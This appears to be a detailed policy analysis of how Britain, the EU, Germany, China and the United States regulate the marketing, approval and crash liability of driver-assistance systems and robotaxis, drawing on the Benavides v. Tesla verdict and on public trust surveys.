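Section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary list terms that businesses may use to promote a vehicle only if the government has authorised it as self-driving. Section 79 covers marketing that uses none of those terms but is still likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally.

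The Department for Transport's *The Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) restricts eight terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". It also restricts other grammatical forms of these terms, such as "drives itself". "Automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only when they describe the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking".

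Both offences are due to come into force on January 7, 2027, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). The maximum penalty is two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Directors and managers can also be guilty if they agreed to the offence or their neglect led to it.

#### Why a clear warning may not help

Under section 78, a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the term confused anybody. The business has three possible defences:

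- The term had nothing to do with automation, as in "self-drive van hire".
- The business aimed the term only at people outside Great Britain, and took all reasonable precautions to keep it from British drivers or to make clear that it was not meant for them.
- The business neither made nor supplied the product, another business wrote the advertisement, and it had no reason to suspect an offence. This could protect a newspaper that printed a manufacturer's advertisement.

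None of these protects a manufacturer just because it prints a clear warning beside a restricted term. Under section 79, however, a business can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions to prevent confusion. Tesla's argument about its warnings would therefore fail under section 78 but might succeed under section 79.

Section 79 also requires courts to assume that an unauthorised vehicle can't travel autonomously, so a company can't defend its advertisement by showing how well its software drives. In California, the DMV relied on the fact that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, but better software might one day change that.

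#### "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)"

If Tesla advertised a Model Y with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to British buyers in February 2027, it would commit an offence under section 78 unless the government had authorised the car. The name contains "self-driving", and Tesla would be using it to sell a car in an advertisement aimed at people who might drive one.

Adding the word "Supervised" would not change that. The Department for Transport concluded in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2025) that a company would still commit an offence if it called its car "self-driving" but added that it operates "under human supervision". It took the same view of "future self-driving capability, subject to regulatory approval", and even of a television advertisement saying truthfully that the company has applied for authorisation, because viewers don't take in every qualification and may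 remember only that the car had something to do with self-driving.

California accepted the name that Britain would ban. The Ipsos survey for the British government gives some support to both decisions. Adding "Supervised" made the most dangerous misunderstanding less common, but many people were still unsure or wrong about the driver's role.

#### "Autopilot"

"Autopilot" is not on the British list and doesn't closely resemble anything on it, so only section 79 could apply. The Department for Transport said in its consultation paper that a company might be able to use the name without misleading anyone, depending on the overall effect of its marketing.

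The legal definition of autonomous travel makes it harder to show that the name alone is confusing. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A person who thinks Autopilot lets drivers take their hands off the wheel may be wrong about the product without thinking it is autonomous in this sense. The more relevant Ipsos figure is the 7% who thought a driver using Autopilot doesn't need to pay attention.

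Nobody yet knows whether confusing 7% of people would be enough to break section 79. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), Britain's advertising regulator, asked the government to explain what would count as confusing drivers. The ASA (2025) already judges whether an advertisement is misleading by its effect on an average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed and observant. If courts used that standard for section 79, an advertisement would probably be legal if it showed an Autopilot driver watching the road, but probably not if it showed the driver reading a newspaper.

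The table gives the likely result for these and some other phrases, assuming that the government has not authorised the vehicle.

| Marketing | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on a car for sale | Offence under section 78 |
| "Soon it will drive itself" on a car for sale | Offence under section 78 |
| "Autonomous emergency braking" | Legal, because it describes one feature |
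| "Autopilot" | Depends on the rest of the advertisement |
| "Tesla Assisted Driving" | Legal, unless the rest of the advertisement is confusing |
| "Join our self-driving taxi trial", with a safety driver in the car | Legal, because the passengers won't be driving |
| "Try our self-driving software", sent to car owners | Offence under section 78 |

#### What the British rules leave out

The last two rows differ because the offences protect people who might drive the vehicle. A passenger who wrongly thinks a test car needs no safety driver doesn't endanger anyone, but an owner who makes the same mistake about a private car might stop watching the road.

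The distinction is harder to apply to Tesla, because many people who see an advertisement for its robotaxis will own a Tesla or be thinking of buying one. Tesla could call the robotaxi "driverless" if the government authorised it, so a prosecutor who thought the advertisement misled owners about their own cars would have to rely on section 79. The government also left the terms "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to be dealt with under that section, according to a summary of a minister's letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

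The offences don't cover what developers tell investors, so a chief executive could tell shareholders that customers' cars will soon drive themselves, and buyers might then read the forecast in the news.

Enforcement may also be slow, since the Department for Transport will generally need to go to court to impose a penalty. Morgan Lewis points out that the same advertisement may break general consumer law, which the Competition and Markets Authority can enforce without a court order. The Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater. This older route may be more effective against a large manufacturer.

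### Germany's deal with Tesla

German authorities objected to Tesla's names long before FSD reached Europe. In 2016 the country's motor transport authority demanded that Tesla stop using "Autopilot" in its advertising (Fortune, 2016). In July 2020 a Munich court banned the phrases "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving" from Tesla's German marketing, after an industry-backed group that polices unfair competition sued the company (The Truth About Cars, *'Language!': German Court Slaps Tesla for Bad Words*, 2020). But by August 2022 Tesla had reportedly won the case (Loveday, *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*, 2022).

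The German government had more influence in 2026, because Tesla wanted its support for approval across the EU. In September Tesla offered to rename "Full Self-Driving Supervised" to "Tesla Assisted Driving". On October 6 the transport ministry said the original name was misleading, since the system doesn't take over the full driving task and the driver remains responsible. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the change as part of a deal in which Germany backs EU approval. The two sides also agreed that the system may exceed the speed limit by up to 10%.

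Within days, Tesla had dropped the old name from its German website but changed little else. Lambert found that the new page was a translation of the American one with a different product name. It still said that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under the driver's supervision and that the system was "7x safer". It ended with a section headed "The future is autonomous", which promoted the robotaxi service and the Cybercab. German buyers now see a more accurate name for the driver-assistance system but read about it on the same page as Tesla's driverless cars.

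UN Regulation 171, the international rule for this kind of driver assistance, also bars manufacturers from describing a system in a way that misleads customers about its capabilities and limits. Like section 79 in Britain, it sets a general standard rather than listing banned words. The standard can be powerful when an authority applies it before approving a system, because a manufacturer that wants to start selling has a strong reason to cooperate, but the authority has less leverage once the system is on sale.

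EU countries may vote on December 15 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving system, according to the *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. France has said it will vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026)).

### China's limits on advertising words

In February 2025, China's industry ministry banned names and marketing that suggested a driver-assistance system could be used for autonomous driving. On March 29, three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed with its driver-assistance system in a mode called "Navigation on Autopilot". On April 16, amid public concern about the crash, the ministry told manufacturers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving", "smart driving" or "intelligent driving".

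According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper, Xiaomi then renamed "Pilot Pro" as "Assisted Driving Pro" and replaced "autonomous driving" with "assisted driving" on its website. Other manufacturers made similar changes, and their sales staff began to stress that drivers had to supervise the system fully.

China's restrictions go further than Britain's in one respect, because they cover "smart" and "intelligent", which don't literally mean that a car can drive itself. There is a case for restricting these words anyway, since a buyer could easily take "intelligent driving" to mean that the car makes the decisions. The wording changed quickly, but that doesn't show whether drivers paid more attention. The crash doesn't show that the name was to blame either.

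### The proposed American rules

Congress has considered a national rule in the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act. The May 19 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), would ban manufacturers from making any claim that would lead a reasonable consumer to think a Level 2 system is, or can work as, an automated driving system. It would also ban them from otherwise exaggerating what the system can do. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, would have to consider the context of each claim, so a clear warning might help a manufacturer more than it would under Britain's section 78.

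The bill would also require manufacturers to give buyers a notice about the system by the time they first use it. The notice would have to say that the system is only partially automated, what it can and can't do, which parts of the driving the driver must do, and how to tell whether the system is on. The buyer would have to confirm receiving it. A video or a message on the car's screen could be enough, but a notice in the owner's manual would not. Manufacturers would also have to tell owners and drivers when a software update materially changed what the system could do.

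Few buyers in the AAA survey had heard about the systems' limits from the seller. The required notice addresses this problem, which a better name can't solve. But the bill defines a purchaser as someone who buys or leases the car before its first sale, which leaves out used-car buyers, renters and borrowers. Manufacturers could reach many of these drivers by showing the notice to each new driver who switches the system on.

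Confirming receipt also doesn't show understanding, because people routinely accept terms on a screen without reading them. A short question about who has to brake for a stationary car would be a better check than an "I agree" button.

Another section of the bill would require the transport secretary to write rules on telling consumers what the driver must do while the system is on. A separate section would set up a working group on educating the public about the difference between Level 2 cars and cars with automated driving systems. The group would consider whether the industry should use consistent names, and would have three years to report.

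These were still proposals in the May text. If a bill has not passed both houses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters have to introduce it again.

### Is it worth banning words?

A list of banned words is easy to apply, which is the best practical argument for having one. A marketing department can check a slogan against Britain's eight terms in a minute, while California needed a five-day hearing to establish that two names were misleading. But the British list took a long time to produce. The Law Commissions, two official law-reform bodies, recommended the offences in 2022, and companies have until 2027 to comply.

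Marketing also reaches drivers who don't read official instructions. The consultation paper cites research in which drivers understood the passages on automation in Britain's Highway Code when they read them closely, but said they rarely looked at the Code in daily life. Their understanding of automation came more from the media, advertising and branding.

The British government also has a reason for restricting these words that doesn't depend on how drivers behave. It plans to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely, and authorisation would mean little to the public if any manufacturer could use the same words without it. The government compares this with "taxi", which British law already stops some unlicensed operators from using in advertisements. If the restriction works, buyers will eventually be able to trust that a car advertised as "self-driving" can drive itself. But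 this will only help if they know the term is restricted and notice when it is missing.

The objection is that people will remain confused after the names change. The European Transport Safety Council supported the British proposals. ITS UK (2025), a transport technology association, also supported them but warned that protected terms could create further confusion. Automated vehicles will arrive in stages and with different abilities, so a user can't tell from a single word when a particular car needs help.

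The evidence on existing names supports much of this objection. A ban can remove a false claim without adding useful information. "Super Cruise" and "BlueCruise" contain none of the terms Britain restricts, yet the surveys found overconfidence among Super Cruise users and widespread uncertainty about BlueCruise.

"Tesla Assisted Driving" is more informative than either of those names because it at least indicates that the system assists, though not that the driver has to watch the road all the time. Owners who used the system under its old name will also keep their habits, since the software drives the same way after the name change.

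These are good reasons not to rely on names alone, but they don't justify allowing misleading names. Using both the list and section 79, as Britain does, seems better than using either alone, because the list stops the most obvious false claims and section 79 can cover pictures, slogans and new words. The American proposal would also require an explanation of what the driver has to do, which neither British offence does.

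The German change also makes it possible to measure how much a name matters. Tesla sells a similar system as "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, and its cars have cameras that check whether the driver is watching the road. Tesla could compare how often the same European owners looked away before and after the change, allowing for any software updates. Comparing Europe with the United States would be misleading because their roads and drivers differ. Lawmakers now have mostly surveys about the wording, so publishing the before-and-after result would give them evidence of how the name affects driving.

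## Who must prove a system safe, and who answers for a crash

The level a manufacturer declares determines what it has to show a government before the car goes on the road, and whom the police will treat as the driver. A company whose car can drive itself around San Francisco, for example, would have to choose between declaring the system Level 2 or Level 4.

### One car, two routes through California

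In California, a company needs no state permit for a Level 2 driving system. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers only SAE Levels 3 to 5 and excludes driver assistance systems that can't drive without a human controlling or monitoring them. The company can sell the car as long as it doesn't suggest that the car is autonomous, and a customer with an ordinary licence can use the system on the day they buy it.

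At Level 4, the same car needs all three of California's permits, one after another, under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out the steps.

| | Declared Level 2 | Declared Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permits for the driving system | None | Testing with a safety driver, testing without one, deployment |
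| Test miles on public roads | None | 50,000 at each testing stage |
| Safety case | Not required | The DMV reviews a description of it |
| Where the system can drive | The manufacturer decides | Only in the conditions named in the application |
| Reports under these rules | None | Mileage, collisions, hard braking, system failures and cars stuck in the road |
| Notice of a moving violation | Goes to the human driver | Goes to the manufacturer |

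The Level 4 company also has to prove that it can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Once its cars are running, it must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit a fleet's size, or where, how fast and in what weather it operates, when public safety requires it.

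The 50,000-mile requirement is a weak test of safety. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A system with ten times that crash rate would have about a 15% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Waymo's fleet was covering that distance roughly every two hours in February. Sidley says California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles.

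The safety case therefore matters more than the mileage. California's DMV has a say in whether a company's safety case is good enough, and it can bring in independent experts. But it asks companies to describe the safety case and how the evidence supports it, not to submit all the evidence. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and very long.

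California has also narrowed what companies must report about takeovers during testing. Companies used to report every time the autonomous mode switched off, even if the test driver was only being cautious, so careful drivers made the software look worse. The DMV decided that these reports revealed little about safety, and now requires companies to report only takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. But a company might argue that software that misjudges a pedestrian, as Uber's did in Tempe, has not malfunctioned, because it is working as its engineers wrote it.

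#### Can the state overrule the manufacturer?

Uber claimed in 2016 that its test cars were outside the state's rules because a person had to monitor them. The DMV now says it can consider other information, such as the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage, when it decides whether a car counts as autonomous. A company that films its car driving with an empty front seat would find it hard to convince the DMV that the system is only driver assistance.

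The state's definition still leaves room for argument, because the technology must both be capable of driving without human monitoring and meet SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. A very good system might be capable of driving unmonitored on most trips and still be Level 2, because its maker requires a supervisor. Applying both parts of the definition to the same car will become harder as these systems improve.

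### Federal law leaves certification to the manufacturer

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the government does not approve the car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall if it finds a defect. The existing standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, and none sets a general test of how well an automated system drives. In July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

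Tesla certified to NHTSA that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, met all *applicable* standards. On September 3, the day the cars went into service, NHTSA opened an audit of the data and reasoning behind this certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply. A company might argue, for example, that a rule about what the driver can see in the mirrors is meaningless in a car with no driver. That may well be right for some standards, but Tesla made the decision itself, and NHTSA is checking it while the cars are already carrying passengers.

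The alternative would have been to ask for an exemption. Brooks (2026), who runs the American consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told Congress that exemptions are limited to 2,500 vehicles. A manufacturer planning to build a robotaxi in large numbers therefore has a strong reason to certify it instead.

NHTSA's response to a complaint about speeding is another example of federal oversight after the event. On September 23 it received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both the Model Y and the Cybercab, break the speed limit in active school zones. On October 9 it opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency listed no crashes or injuries, and opening a review doesn't mean it has found a defect.

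The agency took notice after three videos, so the threshold for starting a review is low. But federal law did not require Tesla to show beforehand that its cars slow down outside a school. This system lets companies introduce new technology quickly, and it relies on someone noticing the problem before a child is hurt.

### The SELF DRIVE Act and the Level 2 loophole

Congress has been considering whether to require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. The January draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system unless it had developed one. The safety case would have to explain, with evidence, how the system drives within its operational design domain, recognises the limits of that domain, responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and obeys local traffic law. A Level 4 or 5 system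 would also have to be able to reach a safe stop by itself.

Under the SELF DRIVE draft, the manufacturer would keep its safety case and give it to the transport secretary on request. In California, by comparison, the DMV sees a description before it grants a permit. The draft would require the safety case to support the manufacturer's own conclusion that the system "meets the needs for motor vehicle safety". A separate House bill on driverless lorries sets a clearer standard, requiring the safety case to show that the vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver.

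The draft would also restrict state law. Once a manufacturer had a safety case, no state could prohibit the sale or introduction of its system "in whole or in part", or impose state crash-reporting requirements. A company could argue that California's permits are a partial prohibition, because they keep a car off the road until the DMV approves it. California could reply that it regulates how vehicles are used on its roads, not their sale. Sidley expects a law like this to raise complex questions about how much authority the states would keep.

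The bill would require manufacturers to report every three months, for at least five years, how many miles their automated systems had driven. This would fill a serious gap in the crash data by letting NHTSA calculate crash rates for all the robotaxi companies for the first time. NHTSA still couldn't calculate them for FSD (Supervised) or BlueCruise, because the bill covers only Levels 3 to 5.

Brooks told the House subcommittee in January that leaving out Level 2 would "federalize the Level 2 Loophole". He argued that manufacturers such as Tesla have used the loophole to sell partly automated cars without adequate safeguards to keep drivers attentive or limit where the system works. He also pointed out that Level 2 systems have been involved in far more deaths over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. That is a count, not a crash rate, but it is still a good reason to include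 Level 2 in a safety law, because a law that covers only robotaxis would leave out the systems involved in most of these deaths.

His criticism of the safety case is partly overstated. He called it "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves, grade themselves" and never hand in, but he acknowledged elsewhere in his testimony that NHTSA could demand to see it. The draft would also let the transport secretary write binding standards for what the systems must be able to do. But he is right in his main complaint, that the limits on state law would depend on a document no regulator would have to read first.

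#### The case for treating Level 2 separately

Supporters of federal rules want to replace what *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) calls a patchwork of state regulation. That goal is reasonable for a company whose cars cross state lines, but it doesn't explain why the bill leaves out Level 2 driver assistance, which mostly doesn't need state permits anyway.

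A better reason is that the bill's tests would not fit Level 2 systems, which can't show that they perform the whole driving task or reach a safe stop without help because they rely on a human for both. Manufacturers can also argue that a Level 2 car already has a driver who answers for it, as Tesla has done in court. Congress would have to write different tests for Level 2, such as how quickly the car detects that its driver has looked away, how it hands back control, and whether it switches on where it isn't meant to work. The case for separate rules is strong, but it doesn't justify having no rules for Level 2.

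The House subcommittee considered a separate bill on driver assistance in February 2026, the Know Before You Drive Act. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) summarises it as a ban on misleading claims and a duty to tell buyers what the system can do. Those rules would better inform buyers but would not require the car to check whether the driver is watching the road.

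By mid-June the full committee had failed to reach bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act. It had approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act without major provisions on autonomous vehicles, though its leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to a larger transport bill, according to Peters and colleagues. Like every bill in this Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act has until January 2027 to pass.

### Approval before sale in Britain and Europe

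In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to be satisfied that a vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally before it can be authorised as self-driving. The Act ties its safety principles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than that of the average driver in Waymo's benchmark, so a comparison like Waymo's would not be enough to show that a car meets it.

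A company must also accept responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. While the system is on, anyone in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. Authorisation therefore settles both whether the car is safe enough and who answers if it breaks the law.

In the European Union, a manufacturer has to satisfy an approval authority before it sells even a Level 2 driver assistance system, which is why Tesla needed Germany's support for a product that Americans could already buy. A system declared Level 2 in Europe still has to pass tests, although the declaration changes which ones.

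Requiring prior approval can delay people's access to a system that prevents crashes, and an authority can miss a rare fault just as a manufacturer can. But under this requirement the company must produce safety evidence to get approval, whereas NHTSA usually has to ask for that evidence after the cars are on the road.

### Benavides v. Tesla

When a Level 2 car crashes, legal responsibility falls first on the driver, who must obey traffic law whether or not the system is on. But the manufacturer can also be at fault. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a death between a driver and a manufacturer.

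On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

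The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the pretrial evidence, much of which was bad for McGee. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed. He knew the car would not stop for signs. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

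The evidence against Tesla showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot disengaged about 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was some 46 metres away, and gave only a visual alert. Tesla also let drivers switch on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, on this two-lane rural road, although it had written in its manual that the feature was for highways and limited-access roads.

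In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got round a lockout by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout. Tesla's systems had recorded all this, but the company had not given him more training or significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

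#### The claims and the verdict

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. She held that McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, adds that the warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks described in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

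According to the defence law firm WSHB, the design dispute centred on whether drivers could use Autopilot in unsafe conditions and whether it monitored their attention well enough. Tesla's public statements mattered mainly to punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

| Award | Jury's full valuation | Tesla's part |
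|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents, for pain and suffering | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | About $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | About $243 million |

The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the figure for the parents, and Insurance Journal (2026) gives Tesla's portions. Angulo's full valuation is calculated from Tesla's 33% share. McGee had settled with the families separately. Tesla refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

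#### Tesla's challenge

Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla argued that the car was not defective, that the company had given extensive warnings and that McGee was the only cause of the crash. It said carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In a decision made public in February 2026, Judge Bloom rejected the request and said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

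The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site relaying a report by Electrek. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation.

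The limit depends on which compensation figure the court triples. Tesla argues for tripling only its own share, which would set the limit at about $128 million and cut the total to roughly $170 million. Tripling the jury's full valuation would set the limit at about $387 million, too high to reduce the total.

Tesla's argument about cause has some force. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. But the jury had to decide whether Autopilot's design contributed to this crash, and McGee's 23 lockouts in three months make it hard to argue that Tesla could not have foreseen his misuse. Canellas and Haga had predicted this kind of reasoning in 2020.

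The verdict shows that telling drivers they are responsible may not protect a company that has evidence they aren't paying attention. It doesn't make manufacturers liable for every Level 2 crash. It was the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash, it applied Florida law to a 2019 car, and an appeals court could still overturn it. Another jury could divide fault differently on similar facts, especially if the car had a camera watching the driver's eyes.

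### Why people blame the driver

Outside a courtroom, people are quick to blame the person at the wheel. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* cites Beckers and colleagues (2022) on cases in which people blamed drivers for crashes of partly automated cars that the drivers had little ability to prevent. The same paper argues that the law encourages this by requiring drivers to supervise the car without giving them the information or training to do it well.

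McGee had plenty of time to see the junction, so his crash was not one of those cases. But if a system fails silently, as in the Munich simulator, with only a second or two left to react, even an attentive driver may be unable to respond. Blaming that driver is unfair, and it makes the next crash more likely if it lets the manufacturer leave the design unchanged.

The habit is understandable because bystanders can see that a driver was holding a phone, whereas engineers need access to the car's data to establish that the software detected a parked vehicle and did nothing about it. The Miami jury had two weeks of such evidence, but police at the roadside don't have it, and most crashes never reach a jury.

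The legal scholars Rachum-Twaig and Perl propose giving the human in a semi-autonomous car a new legal role, that of supervisor. The supervisor's liability would depend on whether the system had provided adequate alerts and information about the road. A driver who ignored a loud alarm for ten seconds would bear most of the blame, while one whose car gave no warning would bear less. This would give manufacturers a reason to improve their warnings. But drivers might feel entitled to wait for an alarm, and a Level 2 system may not detect that anything is wrong, so the rule would have to keep some duty to watch the road.

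### When a robotaxi breaks the law or hurts someone

When a robotaxi runs a red light, a police officer has nobody in the car to ticket, because the passenger is not the driver. Since July 1, 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. The company must tell the DMV about the notice within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's behaviour was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review. The DMV can also demand information about violations or risky driving, as Covington (2026) explains.

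The notice matters mainly because the DMV can use it to limit a company's fleet or hours. Such a limit could cost a large company a great deal of money, whereas a fine that would make a human driver more careful means little to it. The notices are also more informative than ordinary tickets, which concern only one driver, because if one robotaxi speeds past a school, every car running the same software may do the same. Waymo's 12 citations for passing stopped school buses led to a software recall across its fleet.

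When a driverless taxi injures someone, the claim goes first to the companies behind the car. Which company pays depends on whether the cause was the software, the vehicle, its maintenance or a remote employee's mistake, and on the contracts between the companies. Several companies may be involved when a passenger books a Waymo through Uber. Tesla makes its robotaxis, writes their software and runs the service, so it would find it harder to pass a claim to anyone else. If the same model of car hit a cyclist while a private owner was using FSD (Supervised), the cyclist would normally claim against the owner first, and would need to show that Tesla was at fault to recover money from the company.

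A robotaxi company is not automatically liable when one of its cars is in a collision. Another driver may have caused the crash, and the injured person generally still has to prove negligence or a defect. Showing that a human driver ran a red light may be enough, but a robotaxi company could argue that the claimant must find the flaw in the software, which would require expensive experts and the company's own records. The January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act included a sentence treating the automated system as the driver while it is on, but the drafters left it in square brackets, which usually means they hadn't settled the point. Such a rule would make it easier for courts to judge the car's driving as they judge a person's, but lawmakers would still have to specify which company is liable for it.

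The draft does preserve liability under common law, the rules that courts have developed for negligence and similar claims. Brooks thinks the wording is too ambiguous to rely on. He also warns that companies could put arbitration clauses in their terms of service, which would require injured passengers to bring claims in private, without a jury. Those terms would not normally bind a pedestrian who had never used the service, so a passenger and a pedestrian injured in the same crash could have different rights against the company.

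## How a failure in one kind of system affects trust in the other

A court can divide the blame for a crash between a driver and a manufacturer, but the public may also distrust companies that had nothing to do with it. When a private car on Autopilot kills somebody, people who don't distinguish it from a robotaxi may decide that robotaxis are dangerous. They may also decide that they can stop watching the road in their own cars when robotaxis do well.

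The first mistake leads to deaths that add up slowly. If Waymo's crash rates are right, for every 100 million miles people drive themselves instead of taking robotaxis on the same streets, they will have about 20 more crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. The loss is easy to overlook because nobody could say which crashes a robotaxi would have avoided.

The second mistake can kill within seconds. A driver who used to catch 99.9% of a driver-assistance system's dangerous errors may read about driverless taxis, relax a little and catch only 99.8%. The driver then misses twice as many errors, so the car will crash twice as often.

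A robotaxi crash could also make people trust driver assistance less. That might do some good if they watched the road more closely, but not if they also switched off automatic emergency braking.

### Where opinion stands

Americans increasingly trust driver assistance and have become warier of cars that drive themselves, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, published in April 2026. Each summer, the Foundation surveyed between 1,804 and 2,218 people from a nationally representative panel. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the Foundation analysed only the answers of licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it.

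The Foundation asked people how far they would trust a vehicle at each level to avoid a crash. Trust in Level 2 rose between 2019 and 2025, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. People also became less comfortable with the idea of a Level 5 taxi, bus or private car, but more comfortable with a Level 5 train. In 2025, 80.6% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 vehicle might malfunction, compared with 47.2% for Level 2.

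The same shift appears among 316 drivers who answered at both the start and the end of the period. The Foundation asked which level they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. Calculated from its percentages, the number choosing Level 4 or 5 fell from 107 to 80, while the number choosing Level 2 rose from 76 to 100. These drivers may not be typical of the country.

Trust in the two kinds of system didn't rise and fall together, as it should have if people simply lumped all automation together. But the respondents had just watched a video on the difference, so they were better prepared than most people to distinguish the two. The taxi question was also about Level 5, which no company operates, and some people who disliked that idea might still be happy to take a Waymo. The Foundation thinks news coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes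 may explain the concern about higher levels. That is plausible, but the Foundation didn't ask respondents where their concerns came from.

JD Power surveyed 2,898 American vehicle owners in April 2026 for its Mobility Confidence Index, which combines people's comfort with fully automated vehicles and their interest in buying one. The index was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Fewer than one owner in four was comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle.

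Owners became better at identifying full automation between 2024 and 2026, but this has not made them more confident. Trust also depended on the errand. Some 54% highly trusted a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% highly trusted one to transport children.

### Does riding change minds?

Neither the AAA Foundation nor JD Power published separate results for people who had ridden in a robotaxi. Even if they had, a simple comparison of riders and non-riders could mislead, because people who already trust robotaxis are more likely to ride in one.

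In a hypothetical city of 1,000 people, 300 trust robotaxis before the service opens. Half of those 300 try it, and so do 5% of the other 700. Even if nobody changes their mind, 150 of the 185 riders (81%) will trust robotaxis, compared with 150 of the 815 people who haven't ridden (18%).

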